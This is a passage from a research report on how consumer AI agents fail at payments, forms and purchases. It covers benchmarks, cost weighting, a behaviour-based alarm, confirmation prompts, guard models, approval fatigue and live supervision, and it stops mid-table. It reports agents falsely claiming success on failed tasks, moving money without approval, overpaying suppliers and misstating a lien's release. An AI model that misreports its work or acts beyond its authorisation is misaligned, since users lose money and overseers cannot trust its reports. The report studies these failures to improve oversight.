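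In medical administration, the gap between subtasks and whole tasks completed is just as wide. GPT-5.4 completed 82.8 percent of the subtasks but only 26.7 percent of the tasks, which average almost 13 subtasks each. It found the necessary information 96 percent of the time but correctly carried out final actions, such as submitting a form or sending a fax, only 66 percent of the time. Agents often avoided downloading and uploading documents, and they forgot details from one system that they later needed in another. Some tasks also test whether the agent stops when a required document is missing or invalid.

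Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists a higher score, 51.9 percent, for two later Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran its own version of the test, gave the agents instructions for each website and used Opus 4.8 to grade the written answers. Because of these differences, the company warns against a direct comparison. The test conditions can matter more than the model. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 14.8 to 51.9 percent when it received a page's buttons and fields as labelled text instead of a screenshot.

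A separate test of 75 healthcare workflows also found frequent failures. *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows* (2026), a press release from the company actAVA.ai, reports that the best of 30 agents failed about seven in ten. The test again concerned work inside the healthcare industry.

Many benchmarks test shopping agents, but few cover checkout. *AgenticShop* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks only test finding products or navigating a site. WebShop, an early benchmark, scores how well the purchased product fits the request, according to *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026). Such a score would miss a wrong delivery address. The 45 tasks in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) include completing a checkout with the right size, colour or quantity, but on pages designed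 to mislead the agent.

No benchmark appears to test a consumer's agent from start to finish on filing a tax return online, submitting a patient's insurance claim or enrolling someone in a health plan. Scores for hospital and bank work are a poor substitute because staff there use different software, have more training and have colleagues who check their work.

### Why a success rate is not an error rate

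An agent that gives up on a payment and one that sends $1,200 to the wrong company get the same score on a benchmark that reports only passes and fails. The payment benchmark makes it possible to distinguish these failures. Of its 960 payment runs, 175 failed, but only 119 of those included a payment or budget error. In most of the other 56, the agent gave a wrong final answer, relied on poor evidence, wrote an incorrect expense report or did not finish. The rate of payment and budget errors is a poor guide to ordinary shopping, because about a third of the tasks deliberately included dishonest sellers.

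The second version of ClawBench comes closest to measuring wrong submissions on real websites. For each of its 130 tasks, software checks whether the agent's final request was of the right kind, and a language model then judges whether its contents match the instruction. In May 2026, TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard listed only one model, Owl Alpha. It sent the right kind of request in 63 tasks, but the contents were right in only 24, so up to 39 of the 63 submissions (62 percent) were wrong. The overall failure rate of 82 percent doesn't show this, because it also counts the 67 tasks in which Owl Alpha never sent the right kind of request.

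An agent that completes more tasks can also be more likely to cause harm. On the banking tasks with a simulated colleague, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest success rate at 44.0 percent, while Grok 4.7 reached 36.5 percent. Rupawalla then checked nine tasks in which the agent needed approval before moving money. Opus moved money without approval in 11 of the 61 attempts in which it made a payment, while Grok did so in none of its 67.

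Failures within a single banking task also vary widely in severity. In one task, agents had to pay two equipment suppliers and update a file. In 31 of 32 attempts, they overwrote a review note and lost a statement that the supporting papers were attached. In five of its eight attempts, Opus also paid the suppliers a total of $21,320 more than the authorised amount. Either mistake prevents a full pass, but a bank would care more about the overpayment.

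Benchmarks also differ on whether stopping before a payment counts as a failure. *FinalityBench* (2026) describes CFAgentBench, in which the correct behaviour is to prepare a payment and leave it for a person to approve. An agent that did this in ClawBench would fail. Neither rule suits every user, because stopping is harmless if the user is there to approve the payment but may cause a late fee if nobody approves it in time.

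### Weighting failures by severity

A severity-weighted score would multiply the share of runs that end in each outcome by the cost of that outcome, then add up the results:

Average cost per run = sum of (share of runs with an outcome × cost of that outcome)

The table applies this to the $1,200 card payment with invented figures for two agents.

| Outcome | Cost to the user | Agent A | Agent B |
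|---|---|---|---|
| Pays correctly | $0 | 90% | 95% |
| Stops and tells the user | $1 of time | 9% | 1% |
| Stops but reports success, so the payment is late | $30 | 0.9% | 2% |
| Pays the wrong company and the money is lost | $1,200 | 0.1% | 2% |
| **Average cost per run** | | **$1.56** | **$24.61** |

Agent B succeeds more often than agent A but costs the user almost 16 times as much. Wrong payments account for nearly all of the difference, and they are agent A's rarest outcome. A test would need thousands of runs to measure a rate of 0.1 percent with any precision, but most of these benchmarks run each task between one and eight times.

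Such a score would also need a record of what each failed run changed, and a penalty based on how hard the change was to reverse. Finally, the mix of tasks would have to resemble what people delegate, because an average over 80 purchases of a tenth of a cent each is a poor measure of the harm from errors in rent payments.

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) provides a good model for measuring the cost of errors. It estimates what users would lose by filing a system's answers in 100 household tax cases. Overstating the tax costs the user the overpayment, and understating it brings a penalty if the shortfall exceeds 10 percent of the tax owed or $5,000, whichever is greater. The average cost is also the break-even price a company would have to charge per return if it covered its system's errors. The method lets the system pass difficult cases to a human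 expert, so an agent can get credit for recognising its limits.

Agent Money Benchmark also has a cost-weighted score, which estimates how much of each $100 spent on data and on running the model is wasted. It counts the full cost of any failed payment task, so a duplicate charge of a tenth of a cent can turn the cost of a whole run into a "money loss". Claude Fable 5.2 made no payment errors and had the lowest estimated waste, but that was still $21.0 per $100, mostly from research answers that earned less than full marks. The score may help a company choose a model, but it does not estimate what a user would lose to mistakes.

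### When a failed run ends in a claim of success

A false completion claim is a report that a task is done when it was not done or was done wrongly. It can turn a harmless failure into a harmful one, because the user has no reason to try again before the deadline. In the invented example, the failure costs the user a dollar if the agent stops and tells them, but a late fee if it stops and reports success.

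In the most detailed measurement, *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on the model Qwen 3.7 Plus on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld. The agent averaged 82.9 points out of 100, against a human reference of 72.4, and fully solved 290 tasks. Of the 71 runs that fell short, 64 ended with the agent claiming success, six ran out of steps, and one was stopped by the model provider's content filter. The agent had a function for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model.

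In 61 of the 64 false claims, the agent did not tell the user about any obstacle, though it had often noted one in its reasoning. During one failed run it wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", and then reported the task as done. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate deception.

The agent succeeded on 80.3 percent of the 361 tasks. When it reported success, it was right 80.7 percent of the time, so a user learned almost nothing from that report. Claims made within ten steps were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for those made after more than fifty.

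One important exception is that the agent checked whether each task was possible before starting, and correctly refused 20 of the 27 impossible ones. It refused none that it could have done. The seven impossible tasks it missed all ended in false claims, and it never admitted failure on any task once it had started.

A smaller and weaker model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, behaved differently on the same tasks. It declared failure 142 times, but only 44.9 percent of its 214 claims of success were correct. Two agents with different designs and training are not enough to show that agents admit failure less often as they improve, and neither agent was handling payments or purchases.

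There are some signs of the same problem in transactions. In ClawBench, Sonnet 4.6 had to order a burger and chicken nuggets through the delivery service DoorDash. It put both in the cart and noted that they were correct, but its checkout request lacked the cart's identifier, so it placed no order. Zhang, Wang and colleagues class this as a false completion, although the reasoning they quote is about the contents of the cart, not the order.

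Bank-World describes a clearer case, in which an agent told a customer that the bank's claim on a truck's title "has been released", when the record showed only that the agent had asked another department to release it. Agents failed the requirement on the title's status in ten of 32 attempts at this task. Those that handled the money best were not always the best at reporting the title's status. Opus 5.5 divided the money correctly in all eight of its attempts but met the title requirement in four. GPT-6.1 Sol met the title requirement in all eight of its attempts but divided the money correctly in only two.

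Developers do not appear to have published a comparable false-claim rate for purchases, payments or forms. For example, the system-card results that Steel.dev lists for Anthropic's models on medical administration show how often the agents succeeded, but not how often they claimed success when they failed.

### An alarm that watches behaviour

Since the agent's final report was such a poor guide, Kumar and colleagues built an alarm that ignores it and watches how the agent works. The alarm runs outside the agent and changes nothing about it. At each step, it does the following:

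1. It measures six signals: how often the agent's recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working", how unusual the step's timing and output are compared with successful runs, how much the next screen differs from a prediction, how much text the model produces, how the agent's visits are spread over different screens, and how new the current screen is.
2. It puts the signals on a common scale and adds them into a step score, *S*, which is higher when the step looks more like trouble.
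3. It updates a running total, *W*, using the formula *W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ − 0.5).
4. It raises the alarm if the total reaches a set threshold.

Subtracting 0.5 from each score makes the total shrink during ordinary steps, so one odd step does not set off the alarm. If the first three step scores are 1.0, 0.2 and 2.5, the total goes from 0.5 to 0.2 to 2.2. Because the threshold is about 17, the alarm normally goes off only when trouble persists over many steps.

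The guarantee limits how often the alarm interrupts a run that would have succeeded. The researchers chose the threshold using successful runs that they had not used to build the alarm. They started with a threshold so high that the alarm almost never triggered, and lowered it until a statistical test could no longer confirm that false alarms stayed within the chosen limit. They then kept the last threshold that passed. This keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit with at least 95 percent confidence, provided that future tasks resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

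| Limit on false alarms | Actual false alarms | Failures caught | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

At the 10 percent limit, the alarm would catch about 30 of the 71 failures and interrupt about 19 of the 290 successful runs, so about three in five alarms would be correct. Of the roughly 312 runs without an alarm, about 41, or 13 percent, would still be failures. The absence of an alarm is somewhat reassuring, but not enough to justify skipping a check on a large payment.

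The warnings can help if something acts on them. The researchers reran 70 of the failed tasks and called in a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, whenever a warning appeared. Warnings appeared in 38 reruns, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded. The same number succeeded when the stronger model planned all 70 from the start. Some of those successes may be luck, since an agent can fail a task once and solve it the next time. Rerunning a failed payment would also risk paying twice.

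The guarantee does not cover missed failures. At the 10 percent limit, the alarm caught 61 percent of failures on tasks that involved several programs, but only 22 percent on browser tasks, which matter most here. It works best when an agent struggles for a long time, whereas the browser failures it missed were typically short, looked normal, and ended in a confident false claim. The false-alarm rate tripled when the researchers switched to a stronger planning model, so the threshold needs resetting for each new setup.

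The alarm also cannot detect a mistaken belief if the agent acts on it without difficulty. In one document task, the agent carried out its plan smoothly, but the plan rested on wrong assumptions about the required style. A web agent that pays the wrong one of two credit cards on the first try would probably show no sign of trouble either. Catching that error requires comparing the payment with what the user asked for.

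## Asking the user to approve plans and actions

Often only the user can tell whether the agent is doing what they wanted, because nobody else knows, for example, which card they meant to use. Two checks let the user judge this before a payment takes effect. In a plan review, the user reads the agent's planned steps before it starts and may edit them. In a confirmation prompt, the agent pauses and asks the user to approve one action, such as clicking "Pay".

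The two checks catch different errors, because the agent has not yet opened the payment form when the user reviews the plan. Suppose it proposes these steps for the $1,200 card payment:

1. Sign in to the bank.
2. Choose the Visa card as the payee.
3. Enter $1,200, with savings as the source account.
4. Submit the payment on Thursday.

A user who meant a different card can correct step 2 of the plan. But if the agent later picks checking from a menu by mistake, the plan will still list savings, and the user can catch the error only if a prompt shows the completed form.

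| Error | Could a plan review catch it? | Could a confirmation prompt catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses the wrong one of two cards | Yes, if the plan names the card | Yes, if the prompt names the card |
| It never checks that savings holds $1,200 | Yes, if the user notices the missing step | Only if the prompt shows the balance |
| It selects checking in the form | No | Yes, if the prompt shows the selected account |
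| It types $12,000 | No | Yes, if the prompt shows the typed amount |
| It submits again after a timeout | Only if the plan covers timeouts | Yes, if the prompt mentions the first attempt |

An approval prompt can repeat the agent's mistake if the agent writes it from its own understanding of the task. Operator reported the $31.43 egg order as $19.68, so a prompt it wrote this way might have shown the user the wrong total. Copying the payee, account and amount from the completed form avoids this problem, but the user still has to read them.

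### An experiment with both checks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review and step-by-step approval with 248 people recruited online. Some participants could add, delete, reword or split the steps of the agent's plan, while others had to accept it. Separately, some participants checked each action and could approve it, send feedback or fill in the action themselves, while others let the agent run. Combining these options gave four groups of 60 to 64 people.

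Every participant did the same six tasks in random order, in a simulation that moved no real money. They earned an hourly wage, plus five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result. The agent's plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Pilot participants had rated the tasks with flawed plans as riskier, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a risky task from the effect of a flawed plan.

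The table shows how often each group ended with a correct result.

| Task | Agent's plan | Neither check | Approves actions | Edits plan | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
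| Book return flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| **Average** | | **54%** | **53%** | **47%** | **56%** |

The differences between the averages are small and not statistically significant, but the checks did help with particular errors. In the currency task, the plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always skipped the second exchange. A few of the people who could edit the plan fixed this by splitting the step. People who could only approve actions could not add the missing exchange.

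For the trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the agent usually selected an itinerary that did not match the request. Users could not catch this error by reviewing the plan. Having them approve each action raised the success rate from about 5 percent to over 20 percent, but more than three-quarters of the people who could have corrected the itinerary still ended up with a wrong result.

Editing also damaged good plans. He et al. graded every plan from 1 to 5, with 5 for a plan that covered the whole request in full detail. Unedited plans averaged 3.8, while plans from the groups that could edit them averaged 3.6 to 3.7. Edits improved the currency plan slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.35, but made all three correct plans worse on average. For the alarms, this led to significantly fewer correct results.

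In the card repayment task, which closely resembles the running example, the user gave the last five digits of a credit card and asked the agent to repay $12,000 from savings. The plan was to look up the debt, transfer the money and check for upcoming bills, but it had no step for finding the full card number. Participants' edits did not improve the plan, which scored 3.0 before editing and 2.9 after.

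### Why plausible plans misled people

Before the agent started, He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower. About half of the answers in every group were calibrated, so neither check made people better at telling good plans from bad.

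The two groups that could not edit plans provide the clearest comparison, because everyone in them saw the same six plans. Averaged by task, their published results show that participants trusted flawed plans 87 percent of the time and correct plans just as often, so their trust seems to have had almost nothing to do with whether a plan was right.

However, this measure is somewhat unfair to the participants. The card repayment plan scored only 3, but the agent got the right result in 78 percent of fully automatic runs, so trusting it was usually justified. Conversely, the plan for Japan scored 5 and nearly always led to the wrong itinerary. The currency task is better evidence of misplaced trust, since no run in these two groups succeeded. Between 80 and 89 percent of participants trusted the plan beforehand, and over half still trusted the outcome after the agent had made only one of the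 two exchanges.

He and colleagues suggest the plans misled people because they looked plausible. The steps were numbered, followed a sensible order, and mentioned most of what the user had asked for. A person who checked the currency plan against the request would have found both exchanges in it. To spot the flaw, they also had to remember from the tutorial that each main step could produce only one action. The missing card number was also hard to notice because the user had to know what the bank's payment function required.

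Carelessness probably explains some of the misplaced trust. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". But 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one, so most did engage with them. They deleted steps 394 times and added steps only 183 times, perhaps partly because judging a step on the screen is easier than thinking of a missing one.

People who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people who approved actions reported more effort. Involvement at either stage lowered their confidence in that stage, but this did not help them pick out the flawed plans.

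The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so its error rates are out of date. Even with a plan that scored 5, it got 235 of 717 results wrong, nearly half of them because it could not produce a valid action. The findings about people should stay relevant for longer, because a better model can still write a well-organised plan that contains a wrong assumption. Better models should produce fewer such plans, but users will then have less practice at catching them. People may also check more carefully when the $1,200 is their own.

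### Deciding when to ask

An agent that asks before every click saves the user little work, so developers must decide which actions need approval. One method is to give the agent written rules. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, reproduces instructions that the security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained from Operator. The agent had to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, deletion, appointment or message, but it was not supposed to ask before adding items to a cart.

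This rule puts the prompt just before the committing action, so it works only if the agent recognises which click that is.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives early figures on mistakes and confirmations. OpenAI ran the agent without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected users to request, such as purchases and managing email. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe:

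- It sent an email to the wrong person.
- It removed labels from large numbers of emails, in two separate cases.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

Because the test had only 100 tasks, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 21 percent. OpenAI then trained the agent to ask for confirmation. On a separate set of 607 tasks, it asked in 92 percent of the cases where it should have. After a change of model in May 2025, this rose to 94 percent, and OpenAI (2025) reported that the agent now asked before every financial transaction in the test. Operator would probably not have reached the confirmation prompt for the $1,200 payment, because OpenAI had trained it to refuse banking transactions, and it refused them in 94 percent of test cases.

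The January figures also include OpenAI's estimate that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90 percent. OpenAI does not explain how it calculated this. If the agent asks 92 percent of the time, a 90 percent reduction requires users to catch about 98 percent of the errors when it asks. People in He and colleagues' experiment caught far fewer. The estimate may therefore measure how often users get a chance to stop a mistake rather than how often they do. The product has been discontinued, but OpenAI has continued to report on confirmations, including in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

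Another method is to have a second model, called a guard, judge each action before the agent takes it. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) built *WebGuard*, a dataset of 4,939 actions on 193 websites, for training and testing such guards. Trained annotators sorted the actions into three levels of risk.

| Level | Definition | Examples | In the card payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Trivial effects that the user can undo at once | Following a link, typing a review without posting it | Opening the payment page |
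| Low | Minor, reversible effects on the user alone | Adding an item to a cart, changing the language | Saving a nickname for the card |
| High | Significant or irreversible effects, or effects on other people, money or legal position | Sending an email, scheduling a test drive, deleting an account | Clicking "Pay" |

The last column applies the definitions to the running example. The agent pauses when the guard's rating reaches a level the user has chosen. The user can then approve the action, reject it so the agent looks for a safer one, or carry it out by hand. A cautious user could set the agent to pause at the low level and approve every item that goes into a cart.

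General-purpose models were poor guards. The most accurate, GPT-4o, averaged 57.5 percent accuracy. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, caught only 26 to 51 percent of high-risk actions, depending on the test set and on whether it received the page as text or as an image. A small model that Zheng and colleagues trained on their own examples reached 80 percent accuracy and caught 76 percent of high-risk actions overall, but only 67 percent on kinds of website missing from its training. Zheng and colleagues consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use, since even a guard that catches 95 percent of high-risk actions misses one in 20.

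These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better. Risk is hard to judge because the same click has different effects on different sites. Guards often rated a "Checkout" button as high-risk because of its label, although it only opened another page. They also flagged ordinary steps in the middle of a passport application, where nothing takes effect until the user clicks "Submit". A guard with this fault would interrupt the $1,200 payment at the login, the payee list and the amount field, and the user might be clicking "Approve" automatically by the time the prompt for the payment itself appears.

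### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people receive so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests.

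Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

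Part of that decline could have another cause, since people who click through prompts quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers had no code or money of their own at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check. But even if people caught three times as many of these errors when their own bank accounts were at risk, they would still miss more than half.

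For a confirmation prompt to stop a wrong payment, three things have to happen:

Share of errors stopped = chance the agent asks × chance the prompt shows the error × chance the user notices it

If the agent asks 94 percent of the time, every prompt shows the error, and users notice 13.6 percent of errors, prompts stop about 13 percent of wrong payments. Making the agent ask every time would barely change that. If users noticed 80 percent of errors, prompts would stop about 75 percent of wrong payments. The figures come from two different products, so this calculation is only an illustration, but at these values the user's attention is clearly the main limit on what a prompt can do.

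Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Plans come up less often and cover more of the work, so users may read them more carefully. But a rejection doesn't show that the user found a mistake, since they may have changed their mind or wanted another approach. Developers also know their own projects well, whereas He and colleagues' participants judged plans for tasks someone else had written.

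By June 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point turned off checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. When an agent asks too often, users may turn off the important prompts along with the trivial ones.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that more prompts can make a system less safe even if the user never turns them off. The argument rests on a simulation with 125 coding actions, two-thirds of which needed approval or blocking. A guard gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer, whose reliability depends on the number of reviews so far, *ℓ*, and a capacity, *C*:

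Reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, to 60 percent at the 45th review and 20 percent from the 65th onwards. The guard has to send enough actions that dangerous ones don't go through without review, but not so many that the tired reviewer approves them.

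| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, reviewing every action is worse than reviewing about two-thirds of them. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that nobody fitted the fatigue curve to data from real people. Anthropic's experiment supports the assumed decline, but its testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so it doesn't support the assumption about how well reviewers do at the start. The miss rates in the table are high partly because Turan chose difficult actions.

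The simulation also includes no recovery between reviews, so it fits a developer reviewing many actions in one afternoon better than a person approving household payments. Someone who approves two payments a week will not get tired in the same way. They might still get into the habit of approving without checking if the first 50 prompts are all correct, but neither study measured this.

No single threshold for asking is correct, either. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The model labeled 87 of the 125 actions safe as the pragmatic reviewer, but only 45 as the cautious one. Real users probably differ too, so a payment agent might reasonably let one person choose to approve every payment over $20 and another choose to approve only transfers to new payees.

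Occasional tests can show whether users still read the prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the user catches them, much as Anthropic did in its experiment. A bank's agent could sometimes show a wrong amount in a prompt, with the payment disabled, and tell the user afterwards. The paper also suggests tracking whether a user disagrees with the agent less over time, but a falling rate could mean either that the user is checking less or that the agent has improved.

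### Which actions people want to approve

If people can read only a limited number of prompts carefully, it helps to know which ones they want. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work with files, run commands and send messages. The tasks used invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

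| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it first, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked about the most confusing or risky part of the task. Eighteen wanted a preview. Students wanted to give approval much more often for the email than for any of the other four tasks, and each difference was statistically significant despite the small sample.

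Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, in which a user thinks the agent did the work well but regrets that it acted without permission. One student had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review, in case there was something to add or remove. Eight students had a milder reaction in the scheduling task, where they were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

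The same could happen with a payment. "Pay my $1,200 credit-card balance" is an explicit instruction, but some users will understand it as a request to get the payment ready. Even if the agent pays the right card in full and on time, they could still feel that they had lost control of their savings.

The researchers suggest that people want control when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone are not enough. They cite the students' responses to the check on the graded assignment, which students felt little need to approve even though the researchers had classed it as the highest-stakes task. But the agent only recommended a file in that task, and the student could still decide whether to submit it. The responses may therefore simply reflect the difference between an agent that advises and one that acts. The email also got the lowest rating for success,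 so weaker work may explain some of the loss of trust.

None of the tasks involved money, and the students were new to agents of this kind. In the closing survey, 15 of the 20 asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. They had not used such prompts for months, as many Claude Code users had before turning them off, so they might later approve important actions carelessly despite wanting to be asked.

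### Approval without the means to judge

A confirmation prompt also affects who gets blamed for an error. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that developers often rely on users to keep the system safe without giving them the means to do so. Users then risk becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones". The person who clicked "Approve" takes the blame for a failure that other people's design decisions made likely, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

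Passi and Singh say that effective oversight requires the user to know what the agent can and cannot do, see what it is doing, be able to direct it, and be able to step in before an error causes harm. Developers tend to concentrate on letting the user step in, and sometimes on letting the user direct the agent, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. The user can then stop the agent but has no good basis for deciding whether to do so.

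An agent might ask a user whose card payment is due Friday, "Pay $1,200 to NCS Processing from account 4471?" The user may not know whether this company handles payments for their card or whether 4471 is their savings account. If they refuse, they will miss the deadline, but approving could send the money to the wrong company. The record would then show that they approved the payment. Whether they bear the loss depends on the law and on the terms of the bank or merchant.

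The report draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing agents on data analysis. It does not measure how often users take the blame for an agent's mistake, and consumers may find a payment easier to judge than scientists find a long analysis. Still, He and colleagues' currency task fits the argument well. Participants who could only approve actions had a formal say at every step but could not add the exchange that the plan had left out.

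Passi and Singh regard some friction, such as approvals, as necessary because people have little chance to notice errors when an agent works quickly and without interruption. They also warn that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee, since people relax when failures are rare. They propose that developers choose carefully where the user has to stop, and show the few details that matter at that point. Organisations that deploy agents should share the responsibility by providing time, training and clear procedures for reporting failures. A person paying a bill at home has no such organisation to support them, so the developer has to do more.

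Approvals may still help with payments, although they added little to the automatic check in Anthropic's experiment. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six that it had missed. Requiring both would have raised the total from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. But those commands were dangerous in themselves, so a model could recognise them without knowing much about the user. If a request never specified which credit card to pay, an automatic check has nothing to compare with a $1,200 payment to the user's own second card.

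The user can supply the missing information if asked for it directly. Before the agent clicks "Pay", it could show the payee, source account, amount and date from the form, and add that it found two cards and chose the Visa because its balance was $1,200. The user then only has to say whether this matches what they intended, which they can do without knowing how the agent works or how the bank processes the payment.

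## Watching the agent and stepping in

Confirmation prompts cover only the actions the agent pauses for. Between prompts, the user can watch the agent and stop it, correct it or take over the browser. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does. Reviewing the plan can show whether it fits the request, but until a prompt appears, the user has to watch the agent to see whether it is following the plan.

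### What live supervision demands

To stop an error this way, the user has to see the action, recognise that it is wrong, and act before it takes effect. Suppose the agent picks checking instead of savings for the $1,200 card payment. The user has to be looking when the menu changes, remember that they said savings, and press stop before the agent clicks "Pay".

The time a user has to stop a mistake depends on how fast the agent works and how many steps remain. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 400 sessions of people working with a web agent, which averaged about 13 seconds per action on a set of standard tasks. At that speed, if the agent selects the checking account by mistake, the user has about 26 seconds if it still has to enter the date before clicking "Pay", and about 13 seconds if the account is the last field.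 When a shop with a saved card places the order on a single click, the user has no time to step in.

Watching also takes up time that the agent was supposed to save. The standard tasks took just under two minutes on average, and a user who watched every step was busy throughout. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that, besides watching the agent, they set limits beforehand, planned work with it and reviewed the results afterwards.

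### Seeing what the agent is doing

Sometimes the agent's display leaves out the action that matters. In one case that Wang and colleagues collected, the user could not see which files the agent Claude Cowork was removing while it cleaned up a computer desktop. The user found out when a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared.

Other agents show so much information that people stop reading it. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people use an agent for the first time. Each person did two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides, with Operator or Manus, another commercial agent. Most managed reasonably well and rated the agents easy to use.

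Manus kept a log of every action, but it scrolled past faster than participants could follow, and the important steps looked the same as the rest. One participant saw entries such as "clicking element" and couldn't tell whether they were jargon or a sign that something had gone wrong. Several others ignored the log and judged only the final result.

Operator showed less, so many participants didn't notice when it failed. It generally froze without a message when it ran into an error. Participants blamed the delay on the website, their computer's security settings or their own mistakes, and kept rewording their requests until the interviewer stepped in. Across both agents, 14 of the 31 participants met at least one operational error. Shome and colleagues don't report how many of the 14 missed it, so the study doesn't show how often people overlook failures.

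A frozen payment page could be costly for the same reason. A user who thinks on Thursday evening that the page is just slow may not discover until after Friday's deadline that the card company never received the payment.

Participants were also unsure how to step in. One wanted a pause button for when the agent was "going off the rails", and another wanted a stop button. Manus accepted new instructions while working, but some people hesitated to send any for fear of derailing the task. When Operator asked people to use its "Take Over" button to sign in to a slide-making website, one participant thought it was handing back the whole job.

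### Recognising a wrong action

Even a user who sees every action may not realise that one of them is wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. Dark patterns are page designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data or an extra item that the website slips into the cart. They built 16 imitation websites with one dark pattern each. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched Operator do the other eight.

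The participants watched recordings of Operator. They could pause the video, let it play to signal approval, or skip the rest to signal disagreement. The experiment therefore measured whether people recognised a problem and objected to it, but could not measure whether they would have stopped a live agent in time.

Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped people avoid the dark pattern in 14 of the 16 tasks. But in the rates they publish, avoidance was higher with supervision in ten tasks, the same in four and lower in two. Averaged over all tasks, people avoided the dark pattern 72 percent of the time when working alone and 85 percent when watching Operator. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a task's rate by about nine percentage points.

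Much of that improvement was probably due to the agent. In an earlier part of the study, Operator did the same 16 tasks without a supervisor. It avoided the dark pattern in 11 of them and paused to ask the user in the other five. The table gives the participants' average avoidance rates for each of these two groups of tasks.

| What Operator did without a supervisor | Tasks | People working alone | People watching Operator |
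|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the dark pattern | 11 | 90% | 98% |
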